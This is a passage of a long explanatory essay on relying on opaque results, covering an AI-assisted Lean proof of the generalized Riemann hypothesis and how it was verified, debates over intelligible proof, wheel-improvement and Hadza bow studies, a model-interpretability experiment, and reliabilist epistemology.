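The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care, because they came with the release and were not part of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks them clause by clause and points out a "less than" sign that excludes zeros with real part 0. The sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, shows why the sign is needed. It equals (1 − 1/2^s) ζ(s), and the factor 1 − 1/2^s is zero at s = 9.06i, among other places. With "less than or equal to" instead, the statement would be false, and nobody could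 have proved it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it and a careless reader might mistake it for the real hypothesis.

Dozens of people reported that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. They also had to make sure that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a different statement with the same name. For instance, a file could redefine the zeta function so that the theorem became trivial. Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical.

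The remaining risk is that a flaw in Lean itself made it accept a bad proof. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

Lean also lets an author skip a step by assuming it, so checking a proof includes listing everything the theorem assumes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the five final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran an independent checker on all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems rely on, and it found no errors.

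All this shows that the hypothesis is true, but not why. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof."

The proof was therefore generally opaque when it came out, even though anyone could download the code and inspect any line. Mathematicians had already encountered something similar in the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Fukui, that proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. But people had written each of those articles and could explain their own parts, whereas Alpöge's proof had long stretches that no person had worked through.

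### Using the theorem to test for primes

People can use a theorem without having seen its proof. For example, the generalized Riemann hypothesis gives them a way to prove that a number is prime.

The test for an odd number n starts by halving n − 1 until the result is an odd number d. It then takes a base a and squares a^d repeatedly, giving the powers a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on, stopping before a^(n−1). If n is prime, either a^d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, or one of these powers leaves a remainder of n − 1. If neither happens, n is not prime.

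Take n = 2047. Halving 2046 once gives 1023. The remainder of 2^1023 is 1, so 2047 passes with base 2. But the remainder of 3^1023 is 1565, which is neither 1 nor 2046, so 2047 is not prime. (It is 23 × 89.)

A number that passes with one base may therefore fail with the next, so the user needs to know how many bases to try. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that the generalized hypothesis implies a limit, and Eric Bach later proved that, under the same hypothesis, bases up to 2(ln n)² are enough. For n near 10²⁰, ln n is about 46.05, so the limit is about 4,240 bases. Each base takes around 66 squarings, and a computer can run all the tests in a fraction of a second.

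Anybody could run this test before November 2026, but the verdict "prime" depended on an unproved hypothesis. That verdict is now certain, and the user needs to know only that the hypothesis is true. The theorem covers every odd n greater than 1, so it has no hidden condition like the pendulum's starting angle.

Little has changed in practice for people who need primes, because other tests could already identify them with certainty. One, published in 2002 by Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, is fast in theory for numbers of any size and assumes no unproved hypothesis. For numbers near 10²⁰, long computer searches had already shown that the first 12 primes are enough as bases. The proof matters more to number theorists, who had spent decades proving results that assumed the generalized hypothesis.

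### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis.

The estimate bounds the remainder, which is the difference between a weighted count of the primes up to x and its expected value. In Liu's version, the remainder is at most a constant times x^(−1/2+δ), where δ can be as small as one likes. A zero with real part 0.7 would repeatedly push the remainder up to around x^(−0.3), however large x became. That is much more than the estimate allows for large x, so there is no such zero. Zeros also come in pairs whose real parts are equally far from 1/2, on opposite sides. A zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner with real part 0.7, so it can't exist either.

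To get the estimate, Liu compares an upper and a lower bound on a single volume, which a large family of highly symmetrical functions spans. If one ignores a small difference between two dimensions, the comparison comes down to

A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I

Here R is the prime remainder, multiplied by a scale factor, and L and I are error terms. A is a large quantity that appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

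mR ≤ 4L + 2I

The number m, which is about √x, is the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts, which turn one kind of symmetrical function into another. Dividing by m therefore reduces the limit on R by a factor of about √x, which gives the −1/2 in the estimate.

Someone who follows this outline can see why the two bounds imply a square-root law for the primes. Proving the bounds takes up most of Liu's 700 pages and draws on several specialised areas of number theory.

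### Attempts to understand it

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, so at that point a reader could follow the end of the argument but had to trust Lean for its core.

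On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Fukui gives 112,827 lines for the same version, about 76,000 of them code. By that count, the new proof is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. Six checkers had accepted it by the next day.

The computer scientist Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that an opaque proof may have equivalents that people would find easier to follow, and that shorter length is one obvious sign of them. A proof gets shorter when its author names a repeated pattern or uses a concept that readers already know. Sernau's rewrite partly fits this idea, but he also posted an edition for readers that is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one. Past a certain point, making a proof shorter seems to make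 it harder to read.

Liu's paper followed on 27 November. It keeps Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics and cites none of the Lean code. Two days later, Liu and the company Axiom Math separately extended the method to the zeta functions of many other number systems, in quite different ways. Adapting an argument requires knowing which steps depend on the original setting, so this suggests real understanding. It is hard to say how much of that understanding belongs to people, though, because Liu credits AI models with help in reasoning as well as in drafting and checking the 700-page paper.

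Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that requires an average of a prime sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). It starts from a bound on that average, and Holtz states that the paper does not derive the central arithmetic part of the bound.

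Mathematicians can already explain in a few pages how the estimate implies the hypothesis. But to understand why the estimate holds, a reader still has to read either the Lean code or several hundred pages of difficult argument.

### Written proofs that differ from the checked ones

A written proof is easier to learn from than code, but checking a proof in Lean does not guarantee that the written version is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined the two in an October paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Torres reports that they found the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

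This can happen because an AI system that translates a proof into Lean must produce a proof that Lean accepts. If a step in the written version is wrong or too vague, the system may replace it with a different argument. The theorem is then certainly true, but a reader who studies the paper to find out why may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked, perhaps one with a mistake.

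Torres points out that Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof. Anyone who tries to write one faces it again. Lean has established that Liu's main theorem is true, but not that each step in the 700 pages is right. Liu thanks a reader for finding an error, and other readers will have to check the rest in the usual way.

### Tao's stages

Three months before this situation arose, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He based the paper on a lecture he gave in July.

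He divides work on a mathematical problem into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody writes it up so that others can follow it. In the fourth stage, *digestion*, other mathematicians absorb the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally the result enters the textbooks, usually in a more general form and with a better proof. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

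Tao argues that the stages tended to go together in the past because a person who found a hard proof had usually learned something worth teaching. Mathematicians could therefore reward whoever solved a problem first and expect the other stages to follow. AI has changed this by making the first two stages much faster than the others. Tao expects proofs to pile up unread, and calls the result "proof indigestion".

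He thinks good prose from an AI system would not completely solve the problem. Human authors usually leave signs of which steps were hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy can be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. Tao put a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, a Navier–Stokes proof with a clear strategy but a paper that needed more work second, and the Riemann proof last. He expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author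 for help.

His essay also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that other mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete on 20 November.

### Whether an answer is a solution

In *After Math* (2026), written about the Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An *intelligible* proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress. Until recently the two usually came together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are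 not intelligible.

De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had given an answer but not yet a solution. They compare the answer to "42", the computer's answer to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, though they accept that OpenAI supplied much more than that. They apply the same standard to people. A persuasive argument with gaps is not a solution either, they argue, because it may discourage others from working on a problem that is still open.

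In a later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it without taking anyone's word for anything. An expert can do this in practice if the proof is intelligible. With 17 million lines of Lean, everyone depends on programs and on the people who ran them.

Part of this dispute is about the word "solution". De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs secure certainty, and their opponents accept that an explanation was missing. People also need different things from a proof. A programmer who wants to test numbers for primality needs only the answer, while a number theorist who hopes to use the same ideas on another problem needs much more, and for that person the release on 20 November was a beginning. The Riemann hypothesis can therefore change from answered to solved as people come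 to understand the proof, even though the theorem stays the same.

### Objections to mass-produced proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred results at once. In *This is normal bad work*, the mathematician Huiberts (2026) counts 372 results in 719 documents, and complains of serious errors and missing credit for other people's ideas. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did and which steps are new. She says mathematicians have always turned away people who failed to do this, and that OpenAI should get no special treatment.

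In June, before OpenAI's release, mathematicians had drawn up general standards for the use of AI in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Several of its recommendations apply to the release. It recommends that authors disclose the tools they used, make papers easier to review, and actively try to find and credit the sources of their ideas. It also holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread view that AI companies have not respected many of these guidelines.

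Unlike OpenAI's release, Alpöge's was a single result, and its author promised to explain it. But Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that releasing a proof without fully understanding it was "frankly completely outrageous".

### In defence of the release

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, Persiflage (2026) disagrees with Conrad and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Persiflage argues that Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Persiflage also tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, and sees no conflict between that and the proof's release. The post ends with the sentence "Now the work on RH can begin."

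What happened in the following days supports this reply. Rubinstein, Sernau, Liu and Holtz could all start work because the code was public. If Alpöge had waited until he could give the expert-level talk that Tao asks for, they would have had to wait too.

Thomas Hales defends formal proof for a different reason. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". He had learned how hard it is to be sure of a long proof. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and after years of work the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. He then led a project to write the proof out formally, which took about 20 years of human labour. Experts had understood his ideas long before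 that, but nobody could rule out a mistake.

Formal checking can also show people what they have failed to understand. Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist, believed he had solved a well-known problem about magic squares. A referee doubted the proof but, instead of looking for the error, advised him to write it in Lean. AI systems did most of the typing. At the last step, Fukui had to state as a separate claim something his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it.

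An earlier result also suggests that people can come to understand a proof after an AI finds it. OpenAI had proved that there are no Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions very close to 1. Several number theorists developed the argument, and *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (Granville, 2026) gives a more precise version that Granville calls "arguably easier". Claude helped him with technical details, but he credits the ideas to people and to the existing literature.

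However, these cases may give too hopeful a picture. The Riemann hypothesis and Siegel zeros are among the most famous subjects in number theory, and many experts wanted to work on the proofs as soon as they appeared. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October will attract less attention, and mathematicians get less credit for explaining someone else's proof than for finding their own. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants a new and compelling explanation to earn the kind of academic credit that used to go to a new proof.

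## Experiments on using tools and models without understanding them

Experimenters can test how much difference understanding makes by giving many people the same task, varying what each person knows, and measuring performance and understanding separately. Historical cases such as Heaviside's cannot show this, because nobody can repeat them with someone who understood more. The experiments have mostly used simple devices and simple statistical models, which makes it easier to tell whether a person understands them.

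### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on students in Lille. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Lille experiment. Each student tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible, and earned more money for faster wheels. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. The students chose the positions on a computer, an experimenter set the weights, and the students then saw how fast the wheel went.

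The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how good a start it gets. It spins more easily when its weights are near the hub. It gets a better start when the top and right-hand weights are further out, because they help to pull it round, but moving any weight outwards also makes the wheel harder to spin. One very good compromise is to keep every weight near the hub except the top one.

The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. This cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25, and the best possible wheel would have taken about 23.

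After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, when guessing would give 3.3. The later students had much better wheels but were no better at predicting what a change would do, which is part of understanding as defined here. The estimated change from one student to the next was between −0.34 and +0.25 correct answers, so the fifth student could still have been better than the first by as much as one question in ten.

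*Understanding wheel dynamics* (Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan, 1990) reports that bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers made much the same mistakes about wheels as undergraduates did.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Students who had read that the weights should be near the hub did better on questions about the weights and worse on questions about the starting push. Those who had read about the starting push showed the opposite pattern.

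### The Lyon replication

A group in Lyon led by François Osiurak objected to the test of understanding. For each pair of wheels, students could also answer "no difference", which was never correct. The group explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that students may have expected the three answers to be equally common and chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. A student who did this could get at most six or seven questions right, however well they understood the wheel.

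For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel and wrote two new tests. Each test had 24 questions with four possible answers, none of which was "no difference". They also added a control group that never used the wheel. They reported that understanding rose along with the wheel's speed, and concluded that people improve technology partly through *technical reasoning*, an ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, often without words, and to apply what they learn to new situations.

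*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a later experiment in which participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The wheels and participants' understanding of them still improved, and the arrangements became more alike. If people had only copied, poor information should have made the arrangements less alike, so this is evidence that they worked out part of the answer themselves.

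The objection to the test is reasonable, but it does not fully explain why the results differed. Choosing "no difference" too often would lower the scores of both the first and fifth students, which would make a rise in understanding look smaller but not hide it completely. The Lyon experiment also used a wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one and a top speed of 230 metres per hour instead of 154, and its participants were not paid for faster wheels.

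The rise in understanding also doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. According to Högberg's group, people in the Lyon experiment who worked with the wheel without help from a predecessor understood it better than people who had never used it. Understanding may therefore be partly a result of working on a device, as well as a cause of its improvement.

### A third wheel

Högberg and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille but removed the "no difference" option. In some chains, an experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning between attempts. In others, people passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. Neither change made much difference. The wheels improved in all the chains, and scores on the ten questions rose only slightly.

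The written theories improved more clearly. The researchers scored each theory from 0 to 4 for how much it got right about the two factors. The score rose by about 0.4 points per person over the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten questions were not linked to either wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

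That may be right, but the written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read the previous person's theory, so they could score well by repeating it. Speed and theory scores both rose along the chain, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The fifth person's theory was usually worse than the fourth's, which the researchers attribute to a lack of motivation, since the fifth person knew nobody would read it.

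### Passing on a wrong explanation

In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of being given a theory. They randomly divided 200 people into five groups of 40. One group received no theory, and the others each received one written by a participant in an earlier experiment. Depending on the group, the theory was correct about both factors, correct about only one, or misleading. The misleading theory said that the vertical weights should be further out than the horizontal ones, which helps with neither factor.

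Everyone then had five attempts with the real wheel, each paid according to speed, and a final attempt that paid three times as much. Before the wheel ran for the last time, they wrote down their own theory.

| Theory | Wrote it after receiving no theory | Wrote it after receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about both factors | 0% | 45% |
| Weights near the hub only | 43% | 63% |
| Starting push only | 18% | 45% |
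| Misleading | 0% | 30% |

The first row is good evidence that explanations can help. Nobody worked out the full theory alone in five attempts, but nearly half of those who were given it could state it at the end, and about as many chose a final wheel that fitted it. The last row shows the risk of ending up with a useless theory, as 30% of people did despite having accurate feedback and money at stake.

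People given the misleading theory tried as many different arrangements as the others, nearly five in five attempts, so laziness does not explain why they kept to it. But they mostly tried balanced wheels, as the theory suggested, so they rarely saw a wheel from which they could have learned something better. People also seemed unable to tell good theories from bad ones on first reading. Of those given the misleading theory, 35% changed their first arrangement before seeing the wheel roll, compared with 43% of those given the correct theory and 15% of those given none.

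Derex and colleagues give an engineering example. Designers of early aircraft gas turbines attached the blades to the disc too close to the part that sits in the hot gas. This overheated the disc, so engineers had to make it from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost ten years to find the remedy, which was to increase the distance.

### Hadza bow makers

Students using an unfamiliar wheel may not be typical of people who have used a technology all their lives. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied the Hadza, a people in northern Tanzania who hunt with bows. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start imitating bow making at about age three. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled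 bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

The researchers asked how a small change to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. One question was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of an undrawn bow. With a greater brace height, the string pushes the arrow over a shorter distance, so the arrow should leave more slowly. They compared the answers with engineering research on bows.

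The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. The researchers found no evidence that older men knew more than younger ones, or that a few experts knew much more than the rest. People can therefore make excellent bows, and teach others to make them, while only partly understanding how a bow's design affects its performance.

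This study used interviews, not an experiment, and did not follow the improvement of bows over time. It also measured what people could say, and a man who gives the wrong answer about brace height might still adjust it correctly when a bow feels wrong in his hands. Osiurak's group would count that as technical reasoning. Harris did not treat the two theories as mutually exclusive, because he also found aspects of the bows that the makers were more likely to understand.

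### How the results could fit together

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had already found in a computer-based experiment that reasoning plays an important part in producing innovations, although groups produced more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and his colleagues replied to Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud. They saw much of value in the pair's account, but argued that it neglects the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others.

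Some of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, complains that Osiurak and two co-authors do not clearly separate technical reasoning from other kinds of reasoning. If technical reasoning is only ordinary reasoning applied to physical objects, she writes, the experiments show little more than that people in Western countries today tend to think when they use tools. She also criticises the other side for defining copying by the resulting behaviour and saying little about what goes on in the copier's mind.

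Changing the task would distinguish the two accounts better than asking another set of questions. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may succeed while the situation stays the same, but may be unable to adapt it if their materials run out or their surroundings change.

The experimenter could rotate the wheel's starting position by a quarter turn after the fifth person's last attempt, so that the weight that used to be at the top would start at the side. Someone who had only copied a good wheel would leave the same weight far out, while someone who knew why it had worked would move that weight in and the new top weight out. Neither the Lille nor the Gothenburg experiment included such a change. If later people in a chain adapted no better than earlier ones, that would support Derex's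 view, even if the later people scored higher on a written test.

The experiments agree only that people can improve a device, or keep a good one in use, when they understand it poorly or partly. Working with the device may or may not teach them more about it. In all the experiments, users could see the result of each attempt, or whether their hunting brought home meat. People who use a formula often get no such feedback until it is too late to help.

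### Seeing the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a formula better when they can see it than when they see only its output. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model.

The model was a linear formula, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight features, including bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula and its numbers, and others saw only the predicted price. For the ordinary apartments, both versions gave the same price after rounding, so the groups with a model differed only in what they saw of it. Another group had no model.

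The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who each practised on ten apartments. They then saw twelve more, and for each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these twelve were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

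| Outcome | Measure | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Gap between the person's guess at the model's price and the model's price | Much smaller gap with the two-feature formula |
| Following it on ordinary apartments | Gap between the person's own price and the model's price | No clear difference between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one |
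| Correcting a large mistake | The same gap for the three-bathroom apartment, where a larger gap is better | Smaller gap, so people corrected less |

On the ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but their adjustments to the model's price made the estimates worse on average. On the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates, and people who could see the formula did worse than people who could not.

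A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave much the same results. New York's unusually high prices therefore do not explain why people failed to correct the model.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspected that people in the earlier experiments had been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd combination of rooms. The experiments are not fully comparable, because people in the third also had less practice and saw the apartments in a different order. The fourth experiment provides better evidence. The researchers randomly chose some people to receive a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and among them the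 disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The researchers then went back to the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight numbers had done worst at predicting the model and at estimating ordinary prices.

People who saw the two-feature formula could use it, and many could predict its output, but they had only a small part of what understanding it would require. They did not know which apartments it was valid for. The formula has no symbol for bedrooms, just as the pendulum formula has none for the starting angle, so users cannot tell from it that it may fail for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. It also leaves out the reason a bathroom should be worth $350,000, which is that extra bathrooms in ordinary apartments usually come with extra bedrooms.

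These people also received a flat fee however accurate they were, and the three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price. They were not experts either, and an estate agent might have noticed the problem at once. The experienced engineers Gainsburg observed did override procedures when the result seemed wrong, but they knew a great deal about buildings as well as the procedures.

### Overrating one's own understanding

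A user who knows that they don't understand a formula can ask for help, but people often don't realize that they don't understand something. The best-known demonstration is a 2002 experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to rate their depth of understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

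They rated themselves lower the second time. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers also found the illusion in children and adult experts.

People judge fairly well whether they can carry out a series of steps, but not whether they know why the steps work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse these two kinds of knowledge. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, and a person who knows the button may feel they know how the speaker works. Similarly, someone who gets 2.01 seconds from the pendulum formula every time may mistake this for understanding the formula.

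The fall in the ratings is an imprecise measure of what a person has failed to understand. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports that trying to explain one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things. Part of the fall may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. But a general loss of confidence alone would not explain why ratings for mechanisms fall more than ratings for procedures.

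The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the problem will get worse as AI systems make answers easier to get, because people tend to feel that they know what they can easily look up. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. The essay does not test this argument.

The 2025 wheel experiment has some bearing on the second point, although its explanations came from people. Some participants kept believing a misleading theory after testing it on a real wheel. Someone who receives an equally plausible explanation of a formula, and tries the formula only on cases where it happens to work, is even less likely to find out that the explanation is wrong.

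## When a formula that nobody understands may be relied on

The people who rolled wheels and priced apartments in these experiments often understood little about the wheel or the price formula, but someone else always did. In several of the earlier cases, nobody could have explained why the formula held.

| Case | What was opaque | To whom | What stood in for understanding | How errors or limits came to light |
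|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviside's operators | Why one may treat a derivative as a number | Heaviside himself, in part | Numerical checks, putting solutions back into the equations, knowledge of circuits | Some steps gave bad results, and the Laplace transform later supplied the missing starting value |
| Structural software for Sleipner A | How the software calculated the forces | Most designers, but not specialists | A design code, a safety factor, hand checks, formal review | The platform's base sank |
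| Fitted density functionals | Why the coefficients have the values they do | Everyone | Accuracy on known energies | Chemists tested the densities, which the developers had not fitted |
| Ramanujan's series for π | Why it gives exactly 1/π | Mathematicians until the 1980s | Agreement with ten million digits from another calculation | Proofs showed that the series is exact, but another of his rules failed at n = 20 |
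| Eureqa's equations for a bacterium | Why they held, and in what conditions | Everyone | A good fit to the data, including new data | Nobody has published any errors or limits |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Why the hypothesis is true | Everyone, when the proof came out | Lean, other proof checkers, and people who read the formal statement | The checkers found no errors, and the theorem has no exceptions |

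Sleipner A is the only case in the table that ended in disaster, even though its designers could have asked a specialist about their software. Heaviside and the chemists had less justification for their methods, but they could usually find their mistakes on paper. The danger seems to depend less on how many people can explain a formula than on whether its users can catch a wrong answer before acting on it.

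### The argument for reliance

The case for using opaque formulas has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Using a formula safely requires only that it is reliable in the conditions of use.
2. People can show that a formula is reliable in those conditions without understanding it.
3. Therefore, people can safely use a formula that nobody understands.

The first premise is false if "reliable" just means "usually right". Suppose a formula is right 999 times out of 1,000, each right answer saves $100 and each wrong answer costs $1 million. Over a thousand uses, people would save $99,900 and lose $1 million, so they would be better off without the formula. The premise becomes plausible if "reliable" means that errors are rare enough, given the harm they do. Even then, it concerns only safe use, not the understanding of the bacterium that Süel hoped for.

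The second premise is harder to assess, because people can show that a formula is reliable by measurement, track record or formal proof, and these establish very different things.

### Measurement, track record and proof

Engineers can judge how reliable a formula is without understanding it. Suppose they test it on 300 cases, picked at random from the conditions in which they will use it, and it is right every time. If it failed in 1% of cases, it would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049). The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that it fails in less than 1% of cases. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

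But the test cases have to come from the conditions in which the formula will be used. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that many machine-learning models do very well in training and then fail in the real world. Conditions may have changed, or a model may have relied on a misleading pattern in its training data.

People who know the subject are much better at choosing tests. A physicist knows that a pendulum's period depends on the starting angle but not on the mass of the bob. Someone who knew nothing about pendulums might suspect ten factors, and testing every combination of low, medium and high settings would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tests.

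A track record is a set of unplanned measurements, so it can include conditions that no tester thought of, but it is often shorter than it seems. Norwegian Contractors had delivered eleven platforms before Sleipner A. Even if all eleven had been identical and none had ever failed, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 24%, by the same reasoning as for the 300 tests.

A record of success can also stop being relevant. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, the philosopher Juan Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which used a software module that had worked well at the speeds Ariane 4 reached. The module converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the value exceeded that limit. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

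Formal proof supports the second premise best. A Lean proof established the Riemann hypothesis for every zero, including those nobody will ever calculate, before anyone could explain why it was true. Tests could not have done this, because a rule can pass many tests and then fail, as Ramanujan's rounding rule did.

A proof about the physical world, however, applies only where its assumptions hold. A program could verify that T = 2π√(L/g) follows from the simplified pendulum equation, but a clock whose pendulum swings widely would still run slower than the formula predicts. Durán thinks formal verification would have caught the fault in Ariane 5's module. That is plausible only if the engineers had included the new rocket's speed in the data they gave the verifier. Even if nobody understands a theorem's proof, somebody has to understand what the theorem states and whether it fits the case.

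The second premise therefore holds without qualification only in mathematics. In other fields, it holds if somebody knows the subject well enough to choose the tests and to notice when conditions have changed.

### Computational reliabilism

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. After a good cup, the next is likely to be good too if the machine is reliable, but not if the machine is bad and the first cup was luck.

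Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and called the result *computational reliabilism*. On their account, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The researchers don't have to follow its steps, which would be impossible for most simulations.

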